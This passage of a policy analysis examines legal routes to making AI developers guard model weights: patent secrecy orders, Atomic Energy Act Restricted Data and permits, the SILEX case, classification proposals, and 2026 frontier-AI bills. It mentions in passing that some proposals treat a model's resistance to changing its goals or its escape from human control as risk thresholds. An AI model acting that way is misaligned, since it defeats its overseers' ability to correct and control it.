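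Exclusion would still put limited pressure on a developer with little government business. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A developer that sells mainly to the public could accept a similar exclusion and leave its security unchanged.

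## Patent secrecy orders and why they reach few AI secrets

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid private inventors to disclose their own inventions, even if they have no government contract and do not consent. A developer that sells mainly to the public can give up the Pentagon's business, but it would still have to obey a secrecy order. However, the government can issue an order only after someone applies for a patent, and developers usually keep model weights and training methods as trade secrets.

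A patent application must describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, so a published patent on a weapon would show foreign governments how to build it. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, traces the first secrecy orders to World War I. Congress revived the practice in World War II and made it permanent in 1951.

### From application to order

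Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects supplied by the defense agencies. The current list is classified, but a 1971 version included chemical weapons and also solar generators and inflatable boats. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reported the union's claim that 25 examiners do the screening as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The union said this leads to about 50 secrecy orders a year from 600,000 applications. It was trying to show that security is a minor part of the office's work, and the office's own recent counts are higher.

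If the Commissioner of Patents thinks disclosing an invention *might* harm national security, the commissioner opens the application to the defense agencies. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* names the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role the Energy Department has taken over, and lets the president add others. President George W. Bush added the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. If any of these agencies concludes that disclosure *would* harm national security, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency concerned can obtain an order by concluding only that disclosure *might* harm national security.

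A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Act sets no limit on renewals. An order in force during a war or a declared national emergency continues until some months after the war or emergency ends.

The owner can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to a defense agency, which decides it. After a refusal, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Few owners petition. The office expected five petitions a year to lift orders and 20 to modify them or permit a disclosure (USPTO, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025), although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The owners of those inventions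 may have little reason to object.

Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits the owner's claims against the government.

Inventors cannot avoid the screening by applying abroad first. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires a person who makes an invention in the United States to get a license before seeking a foreign patent, unless six months have passed since filing at home. An inventor who files abroad without one loses the US patent, unless the omission was an honest mistake and the application disclosed nothing that called for secrecy. A willful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order. The Patent Office treats an ordinary US application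 as a request for this license.

### Three types of order

The examination manual, USPTO's *120 Secrecy Orders* (2022), describes three types of order. The Patent Office's figures for fiscal 2024, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show how often defense agencies used each:

| Type | What it covers | What the owner may do | New Defense Department orders, fiscal 2024 |
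|---|---|---|---|
| I | Unclassified military or space technology under export control | Disclose it for legitimate business, within the export rules | 145 |
| II | Classified or classifiable information whose owner has signed a Defense Department security agreement | Disclose it only as the NISPOM allows for classified information | 103, including 9 of foreign origin |
| III | Other harmful information, including classifiable information whose owner has no such agreement | Disclose it to nobody without the commissioner's written consent, unless a permit relaxes the rule | 102 |

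The Type II secrecy order is the closest link between patent secrecy and cleared-contractor duties. It depends on DD Form 441, the agreement every company signs before it receives a facility clearance. USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains that the owner's duty to guard the invention as classified comes from this agreement. A Type II order therefore applies the industrial security rules to a company that has already accepted them, but it cannot bring a new company under them.

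According to the 1991 description, Type III exists because some inventions contain information that officials would classify for its content but cannot, since the government has no known property interest in it. Privately trained weights fall outside the classification system for the same reason. In 1951 Congress let the government forbid disclosure of such information when it appears in a patent application, but the owner does not have to protect it as classified.

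A developer with no security agreement could therefore face a stricter ban on disclosure than a defense contractor, but much looser security duties. The manual requires only "adequate protection" that keeps unauthorized people out. It does not require the developer to obtain clearances, limit foreign ownership, run an insider-threat program or admit inspectors.

A secrecy order on an AI developer's private invention would not normally bring in the 110 security requirements that defense contractors follow for controlled unclassified information. The Department of Defense's *Secrecy Orders* lists these orders as a category of that information, but the requirements apply to a company through its contracts, and the invention, like the developer's commercial weights, would normally fall outside the category.

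### How many orders are in force

The latest available count comes from the patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, who reported 6,543 orders in force and 18 new "John Doe" orders for fiscal 2025. John Doe orders are the ones that matter most for a frontier developer with no federal funding, because they fall on private inventors who are neither government employees nor contractors. The earlier figures are the Patent Office's own, as the Federation of American Scientists obtained them:

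| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,792 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 18 |

The total has grown mainly because agencies renew old orders and seldom lift them. In fiscal 2024 they also obtained 356 new ones, nearly three times as many as the year before, but none was a John Doe order. Much of the increase came from Type II orders, of which agencies had obtained nine in the previous four years combined. The government has been using the Act more, but mostly on inventors it already has a relationship with.

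### When inventors fought back

In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA) sought secrecy orders on two civilian inventions: an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and several partners in Seattle. Both cases drew wide publicity, and the government lifted the orders within months. The NSA's director said in 1979, as quoted by Nestor, that if "the individual" had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order," so the order had depended on the inventor's choice to seek a patent.

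An owner who cannot get a secrecy order lifted can claim compensation from the agency responsible once the Patent Office says it would grant the patent but for the order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. An owner who never made a claim can sue in the Court of Federal Claims after the patent issues.

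A 1980 House report called this right "more illusory than real." One reason, Hansen explains, is that an owner must prove what the invention would have earned, and a product that secrecy kept off the market has no sales record. The government can probably also block a claim that would require new classified disclosures. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court let an inventor's case go forward behind closed doors, but only if a closed trial posed no serious risk of revealing military secrets.

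The clearest free-speech challenge came from Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sued the Air Force in May 2014, seeking compensation and arguing that a secrecy order on the invention had unconstitutionally stopped them from talking to potential customers. In September 2015 the judge dismissed the speech claim because the government had already lifted the order, so any injury was in the past. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the couple settled that December for $63,000. The court never decided whether the order was an unlawful prior restraint (a government ban on speech before publication).

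Nestor argues that this traps inventors, who risk prison if they speak while the order is in force and lose their standing to sue once it ends. A frontier developer could better afford to sue while an order was active, with the court's records sealed, but it would still face the government's claim that the evidence was too secret to use.

Inventors cannot get a secrecy order just by asking for one. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), an inventor asked the government to suppress his own patent application for a cheap way to separate uranium for peaceful uses or bombs. The Defense and Energy Departments refused, and a federal judge in Illinois found the danger he described too remote to give him standing.

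### What an order could catch at a frontier developer

According to Nestor, inventors usually seek patents because they often have to reveal an idea in order to sell it, and without legal protection the buyer can take it for free. A frontier developer has less need for that protection because it can sell access to a model while keeping the weights and training methods on its own computers. If it does patent a training method, it has to describe the method, but it can normally do so without disclosing the weights the method produced.

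Still, developers might seek patents on a cheaper way to train models, a new chip, or a technique for finding flaws in software. A secrecy order on any of these would cover the invention in any form, not just the application. The company could not describe it in a research paper or tell employees who did not already know of it, except as the order permitted. The order would also cover later patent applications that contained a significant part of the invention.

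The manual's rule on telling people about an order is awkward for companies with foreign researchers. The company must tell any US citizen in the United States who already knows about the invention that the order exists. It must not mention the order to a foreign national in the country who knows about the invention, and must instead give the Patent Office that person's name and address and the date of the disclosure. A developer might therefore have to conceal the order from a foreign researcher who helped make the invention.

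The government could plausibly argue that an order on a training method also covers weights that reveal how the method works, because the Act protects "material information" about an invention. Other weights are products of the invention, and nothing in the Act extends an order to everything a company makes with a secret method. The Act also forbids disclosure but not use, so the developer could keep training models with the method and selling access to them as long as it did not reveal the method.

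Developers can also avoid the Act by not seeking a patent, or by publishing before they file, since an agency has little reason to suppress information that is already public. US law gives inventors a year after their own publication to file, and since 2013 this grace period has covered more kinds of disclosure abroad. A developer that wants patents in Europe or China has a reason to file before publishing, because grace periods there are much stricter. Under the regulations, the Patent Office will not show defense agencies applications for inventions made outside the United States, such as in a developer's London laboratory.

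The executive branch could widen the screening on its own. Agencies could add AI training methods to the review list, and the president could designate another department as a defense agency. Both steps would catch more applications but also give developers a stronger reason not to file. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on keeping economically significant patents secret, but that expansion would also have applied only to inventors who sought patents.

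### What Congress would have to change

Congress would have to separate secrecy orders from patent applications to reach unpatented AI work. The Atomic Energy Act offers a partial model. It requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing atomic energy or special nuclear material, such as plutonium, to report it to the Energy Department or describe it in a patent application within 180 days of having reason to think it useful. An AI version could require developers to report dangerous capabilities or important training methods, though a 180-day deadline would be slow in a field where models improve within months.

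A reporting duty alone would not keep anything secret. According to the 1991 description, the Energy Department's special authority over nuclear patent applications only lets it review them, and it must still request an ordinary secrecy order to withhold a patent. Congress would therefore have to authorize orders on unpatented work and define what they covered, since a file of weights is not obviously an "invention." In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research but argue that the authority must come from Congress.

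Congress would also have to rewrite the compensation rules. An owner can currently claim compensation once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable, which never happens with a trade secret. Congress would need to choose another starting point for claims and decide how to value a model that the owner could still use but not fully disclose.

Most importantly for preventing theft, the new law would have to require owners to protect an invention as well as keep it secret. A company can obey a secrecy order and still lose the invention to a hacker. The law would need to expressly require owners to secure computers, vet staff and admit inspectors, duties the 1951 Act doesn't spell out for an owner without a security agreement.

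## Proposals to classify frontier weights or designate them as protected assets

The Atomic Energy Act protects nuclear secrets that a private company creates with its own money, even if the company never applies for a patent or signs a government contract. Several writers and members of Congress want comparable protection for frontier AI. The Act covers only nuclear subjects, so it is of little direct use to them. But Congress could use the permits that the Energy Department issues under the Act as a model for imposing something close to cleared-contractor duties on a firm that does no work for the government.

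### The case for nuclear-style secrecy

Arnold compares frontier developers to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs. A drug regulator can rely on disclosure because it mainly needs to know whether the product is safe. But disclosure does not prevent espionage, and prosecution usually comes too late because convicting a thief does not undo the theft. Arnold fears that China could use stolen work to build artificial general intelligence first and gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Arnold makes this case despite having written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy.

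The history of the atomic bomb offers some support. Mark and Scher write that physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding their own results around the start of the Second World War. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Withholding the paper may therefore have set back the German program. But the physicists withheld it voluntarily, and most of the basic science was already public. Congress extended the wartime controls into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*.

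### What the proposals would designate

Arnold would sort AI models into three tiers and leave the lowest one unregulated. Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which agencies would classify research findings. H.R. 3919, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would direct the National Security Agency to write an "AI Security Playbook" for systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security. Congress Docket's *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies* notes that these include privately owned systems.

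Two other proposals would give the government access to models. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* raises concerns about models that companies use internally for months before announcing them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory program under the Energy Department.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | Threshold | Duties on the developer |
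|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold, middle tier | Weights, new algorithms and model designs | A White House task force would draw the line | Intermediate risk | Secrecy, safety tests and public disclosures |
| Arnold, top tier | Models and the methods for building them | The same task force | Autonomy, strategic planning, resistance to changing its goals, military uses | Cleared staff, audited data centers, insider-threat training |
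| Mark and Scher | AI research | Agencies chosen by Congress | Not specified | No publication until declassified |
| H.R. 3919 | Advanced AI systems | The NSA writes the playbook | Expert-level ability in fields such as hacking, weapons of mass destruction or AI research | None |
| America First Policy Institute, strongest option | Unreleased models | The president, using classified tests | At or above the company's best existing model | Give security agencies access |
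| Energy Department bill | Frontier models | Congress | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Hand over weights, code and data on request |

Only Arnold's top tier resembles the duties of a cleared contractor. The America First Policy Institute argues that a foreign state that stole an unreleased model could have better hacking tools than the US government. That is a good reason to guard the model, but the institute's three options concern access and reporting. If officials received copies of the weights, as the Energy Department bill would allow, a thief could also steal them from the government.

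The playbook is closer to a security standard. It would identify weak points at leading developers and in their data centers and explain how to detect and stop theft, and part of it would be public. The bill would also have the NSA plan for building highly secure AI systems under government control. It creates no new rules or enforcement powers, according to Congress.wiki. A similar provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act covers personnel vetting, insider threats and counterintelligence, and ClearanceJobs compares it to a security officer's checklist. An agency with power over developers could later make such a list binding.

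Setting a threshold is difficult under all these proposals. Officials can estimate computing power before training begins, but a more efficient model may fall below the threshold and be just as dangerous. Under the Energy Department bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but it requires a working model, so the weights could be stolen before the test is run.

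The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested regulating the developer as a whole instead of each model. Such rules could cover research secrets and insider sabotage, which are not specific to any one model. They would also apply before training ends, so they suit a security duty better than a label that officials attach to finished weights.

### How the Atomic Energy Act reaches private information

The Energy Department's regulations define Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes information that the government has declassified. Ordinary classification requires government ownership or control of the information, but Restricted Data does not, because the definition covers "all" such data.

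The department has nonetheless limited its use of this power over private work. Under the rule reprinted in FindLaw's *Can information generated by private entities*, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not describe the information and must protect the private party's interests. The department adopted these limits in the late 1990s, after public interest groups objected to classifying private work at all.

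These limits complicate the popular description of nuclear information as "born secret." In practice, one of two senior officials should issue a written decision before the department treats a company's research as secret, if the company did the work without a government contract.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who communicates, receives or tampers with Restricted Data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the Act. These provisions target people who spread or steal secrets, while the detailed duties to guard secrets come from Energy Department regulations.

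### Permits that carry security duties

A company that wants to use Restricted Data about civil nuclear technology in its own business can apply for an access permit without having a government contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), better known as 10 CFR Part 725, sets the terms. A corporate applicant must be organized under US law, and companies controlled by certain foreign countries cannot apply. Applicants for data on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, must be free of foreign ownership, control or influence.

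The security duties are in 10 CFR Part 1016, most recently overhauled in the Department of Energy's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017). The company submits a security plan with a floor plan, and the department surveys the site before approving it. The company must then:

- give access only to people whom the department has cleared and who need the information;
- store the material in approved containers or vaults, or in guarded areas;
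- use only computers and networks that the department has approved;
- log access to secret material and record what happens to it;
- admit inspectors whenever the department considers it necessary.

Where the rules call for armed guards, they specify the caliber of the guards' pistols. These duties closely match what the NISPOM requires, but a permit holder that breaks them can face an injunction as well as the loss of its permit, and a willful violation can be a crime.

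The isotope-separation permit is the most useful precedent for AI. Its special terms apply whether or not the company wants the government's data, and they cover Restricted Data that the company develops itself under the permit, so an enrichment firm may have to protect its own discoveries. The firm must also send the department quarterly technical reports, open its experimental equipment to inspection, and license its inventions to the government at reasonable royalties. Every permit holder gives up claims for compensation if the government imposes a secrecy order on an invention that resulted from its access. A frontier developer would probably fight the licensing requirement and the compensation waiver harder than the physical security requirements.

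The Energy Department estimated in 2017 that there had historically been between zero and five permit holders, so their experience is little evidence of how these duties would work at a developer with thousands of staff. The executive branch can also change the rules behind the permits. In May 2026 the department issued a rule that would have made Parts 725 and 1016 expire after five years unless it extended them, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years*. The department withdrew that rule in July but kept a matching proposal open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

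### The SILEX case

The clearest example of the U.S. government classifying a private company's technology began in Australia, where Silex Systems started developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers in 1992. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use, and a cheap, compact method could help a country hide a weapons program. The American enrichment company USEC bought rights to the process in 1996.

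In June 2001 the energy secretary classified parts of the SILEX process as Restricted Data. The short notice, published on govinfo, describes the information as privately generated. It was the first such notice under the rules of the late 1990s. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reports that an Energy Department official called the classification process "non-adversarial" and that the owners did not contest the decision. No court therefore had to decide whether the government could classify privately generated information.

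Secrecy News later acknowledged in a correction that SILEX was not unique. The head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology. A former head of the office recalled that some laser-fusion work by the company KMS Fusion was classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to report when they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification.

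SILEX remained a commercial venture after the government classified it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina to use the process. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* describes a test module running in the same state, built by a company that Silex majority-owns. Supporters of classified AI can fairly cite this as evidence that a firm can develop a secret technology commercially. But uranium enrichment was already a heavily regulated industry with a few specialist firms, and the government classified SILEX before it had a commercial plant, whereas leading AI developers already have millions of customers.

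### Whether some weights are already Restricted Data

A model trained on enough physics might be able to explain how to build a nuclear weapon. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the weights of such a model might already be Restricted Data if the developer publishes them. Anyone could then download the model and query it for the information. They suggest that the status might apply to the whole model or only to the weights that hold the nuclear information, though engineers would struggle to separate those weights from the rest.

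Training only on public documents would not necessarily help the developer. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge accepted that an article could reveal a secret through the way it combined public sources. Zhang and Henderson also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design a bomb on paper in 1976. They say the government classified his work.

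They treat closed models differently, suggesting that if a developer can stop the model from revealing nuclear secrets, perhaps only an answer that gets past the safeguards would be Restricted Data. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines Restricted Data by its subject. A closed model's weights hold the same information as an open model's, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters. If the theory is right about open weights, the government could try to extend it to closed ones.

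Criminal liability also depends on the developer's state of mind. Publishing weights that happen to contain a bomb design is a crime only if the developer meant to injure the United States or had reason to believe someone would use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think this protects developers less than it seems. The judge in the *Progressive* case largely inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information, and Anthropic warned publicly in 2024 that frontier models were moving closer to nuclear and other catastrophic risks. A prosecutor could quote such warnings. A developer that had tested its model and removed the dangerous information it found would have a good response.

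Even if courts accepted the whole argument, it would give the government little power over frontier AI in general. A model does not contain Restricted Data just because it can break into a power grid or design a virus. A developer could also filter information about nuclear weapons out of its training data, and would then have no duty under the Act to guard the weights.

The permit system would not help with the models Zhang and Henderson have in mind, because Part 725 excludes information about atomic weapon design. A developer whose weights contained a bomb design could not get a permit to keep it. The government would more likely demand that the developer remove the information or withhold the model. Zhang and Henderson want officials to publish thresholds and testing guidance first, which would help smaller developers that have no private contacts in government. They also doubt that controlling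 information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

### Objections to classifying a commercial product

Critics reasonably ask how a product used by hundreds of millions of people can be a state secret. The reply is that a developer can sell a model's outputs without disclosing its weights, just as a SILEX plant could sell enriched uranium without revealing its laser technology. The comparison is imperfect because a rival can distill a model from its outputs, while a buyer cannot learn how the plant works from the uranium. The reply also fails for open-weight models, since their developers release the weights themselves.

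Selling a model's answers still requires copying its weights to many data centers. Under Part 1016, a permit holder may send Restricted Data only to approved facilities and may not export it without the Energy Department's permission. If Congress applied those rules to weights, a developer would need government approval for every rented data center that ran its model and every server abroad. Foreign customers could still use the model on servers in the United States, but the service might be slower and some governments would object.

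The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and regards this as an espionage risk. It also means that requiring a clearance for access to weights would probably be very disruptive. The number of people is less of a problem. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, far fewer than the government already clears. The developer could also limit clearances to people who handle the weights directly, if it built tools that let other researchers run experiments without copying the file.

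Classifying research would do much more harm to science than classifying weights. Leading developers already keep the weights of their best models private, so classifying them would take away little that academics have now. Research methods are also harder to secure because, as the research organization RAND notes, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight high-end AI chips' worth of computing to devise about half of the innovations behind two major models. Officials could not easily find every group capable of such work, and a rule that silenced American academics might not stop others from making the same discoveries.

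American secrecy rules do not bind a developer in China that publishes its weights. Supporters can answer that the rules are meant to keep American work out of foreign hands. Beijing may also have reasons to restrict its technology, and in July 2026 it was reportedly weighing export limits that could cover open-weight models (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Still, secrecy is worth less when a competitor is close behind. If a free foreign model can do the same things six months later, the government will have cleared staff and approved data centers to protect a short lead.

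RUSI also objects on democratic grounds that when governments treat frontier AI as a security matter, most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say in the consequences. Classification would make this worse, because outside experts could not examine the evidence for calling a model dangerous.

### A lighter designation

The government can restrict sensitive information without classifying it. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) amended rules against the unauthorized spread of certain unclassified nuclear information. Safeguards Information, which covers security details at nuclear plants, is a similar category. People who handle such information do not need a full security clearance.

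Congress could create a comparable category for the weights of especially capable models. As with secrecy orders, a ban on disclosure would not be enough to prevent theft, so the law would also have to require access logs, secure computers, background checks and reports of suspected theft. Foreign engineers who passed the checks could keep working. Because the checks would be less thorough than a full clearance investigation, the government would accept a higher risk of missing someone whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

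Full classification would cause less commercial trouble for an unreleased model, which has no customers yet. Unreleased models may also be the most valuable to steal. But a developer's researchers work on them every day, so clearance rules would disrupt research most at that stage. The lighter protected-asset category suits a model on sale much better, and a developer could apply the same controls from training through release without moving the work into a classified facility.

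Congress would need to give either designation an end date. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, as the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains, because a bomb design can stay dangerous for generations. A model that leads the world may be weaker than a free one within about a year. Without an end date, its developer would still have to pay guards to protect it until an official removed the designation.

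## The case for a new statute and the bills before Congress

Congress could pass a law requiring developers to protect their model weights, so that officials would not have to find that authority in laws on defense supply, exports or patents. As of early December 2026, several frontier-AI bills are before Congress. They are meant mainly to keep developers from releasing dangerous models, and contain much less on preventing theft of the weights.

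### Why supporters want Congress to act

The legal argument for a new statute is that it would give the government clear authority. If the government used an existing law against an unwilling developer, the developer could reply that Congress wrote that law for something else, such as aluminum shortages or patent applications. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to show clear authority from Congress for steps of vast economic or political importance. Ordering the leading AI companies to vet their researchers could well be such a step. A law that expressly required vetting would answer this objection, though the companies could still raise constitutional ones.

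A statute can also cover every developer above a threshold. The Commerce Department's June letter bound only Anthropic, a contract binds only the company that signs it, and the September Accord is a voluntary promise by six companies. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation is needed to put independent monitors inside every AI company. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, later introduced one of the main bills.

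Some supporters of a new statute distrust rules that companies write for themselves. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits (ARI 2026). The letter is about AI systems that escape human control rather than espionage, but the same concern applies to the theft of model weights, since developers now decide for themselves how well to guard them.

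Enforcement also depends on Congress, because only Congress can fund enough inspectors, even if an executive order creates their duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to test models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would work only if CAISI had enough staff to test on time. Security inspections would depend on staffing in the same way.

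Finally, a statute can give companies a fair chance to object. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would require the Commerce Department to use ordinary rulemaking, with public notice and comment, and courts can normally review the resulting rules. Anthropic had no such opportunity in June, when it received a letter that took effect at once. But Congress could limit court review in a new law, as it did for export controls.

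The president can take some steps without a new statute. Commerce can already restrict who receives model weights, and defense agencies can write security terms into their contracts. The government needs a statute mainly to require background checks, ownership limits and inspections at a developer that sells it nothing and needs no license.

### The bills compared

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier-AI bills: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

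FRONTIER exists in two versions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first as H.R. 9925 on July 23, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a cosponsor. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Three House members released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2 but have not yet introduced it.

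*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in November, is a policy outline, not a bill, and names no author or sponsor. It is included here because, of the proposals compared, it comes closest to how the government supervises defense contractors.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | November framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; duties grow with revenue and spending (July text) | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers | Companies building the most advanced models |
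| Duty to secure weights | Yes, under a plan the developer writes and must follow (July text) | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | Implied; examiners would test whether safeguards protect models from theft |
| Who writes the standard | The developer, within minimum requirements from Commerce (July text); no binding federal safety standards (revision) | Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations | The government | The standards agency NIST, with energy, defense, intelligence and health agencies |
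| Who checks | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal examiners with full access to facilities |
| Staff vetting | Not a required part of the plan (July text) | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | Not mentioned |
| Sanctions | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Civil penalties, blocked releases, liability to third parties | Civil liability and penalties for companies that conceal serious risks in defense AI |
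| Status and timing | July version in committee; plans due a year after enactment | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Hazard levels due within six months |

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the clearest clause on theft. It applies to a "large frontier developer," which must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The company would have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to cover cybersecurity to prevent unauthorized modification or transfer of nonpublic weights. Every year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it was following the plan.

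The strength of that clause would depend on the Commerce Department. The July text would require a new under secretary for AI security to set, within 180 days, minimum requirements for every topic the plans must cover. An ambitious official might use this power to demand access logs and isolated servers. A developer could answer that Congress had let Commerce regulate only the contents of a plan, not the security measures themselves. The revision favors the developer's reading if, as Hashim and colleagues report, it sets no binding federal safety standards.

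The July text also defines catastrophic risk narrowly for a law meant to stop spies. The definition covers only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. The list does not include a theft that merely gives a rival state a better model. The under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Commerce could not extend the law to equally dangerous models if developers learned to train them with less computing power.

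MONITOR would require a developer to get a license before it releases an advanced model. Regulators commonly attach security conditions to licenses, and Congress could let Commerce do so here. But a developer may use a model internally for months before it applies for a license, and a thief could copy the weights during that time.

SAFE AI would apply earlier, because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. CAISI could require a developer to maintain a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. These powers over research are large, but none would require developers to post guards or run background checks. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A hacker who used a stolen model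 to attack a hospital would be acting deliberately, so the developer could argue that this clause did not apply.

The November framework also focuses mainly on dangerous models, and it mentions theft only as something examiners would check. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department categorizes nuclear hazards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and test whether the safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse. The framework compares these examiners to the Defense Department staff who work in weapons factories. But those staff are there because the government is buying the weapons, so examiners at a purely commercial developer would need to get their authority from the statute.

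Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, lists another bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18. Mills says it contains a mandatory federal requirement, unlike the voluntary framework that President Trump created in June. The bill is not among the three that Hashim and colleagues consider serious. It would bring developers closer to contractors' duties only if the requirement covered how they guard their models, not just how they test them.

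### Earlier bills and present prospects

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced a frontier-AI oversight bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have put that office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The following year Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an Energy Department testing program in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model, and the security company ObjectSecurity notes that violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill would also let the department demand a copy of a developer's weights.

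None of the current bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were then pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by January.

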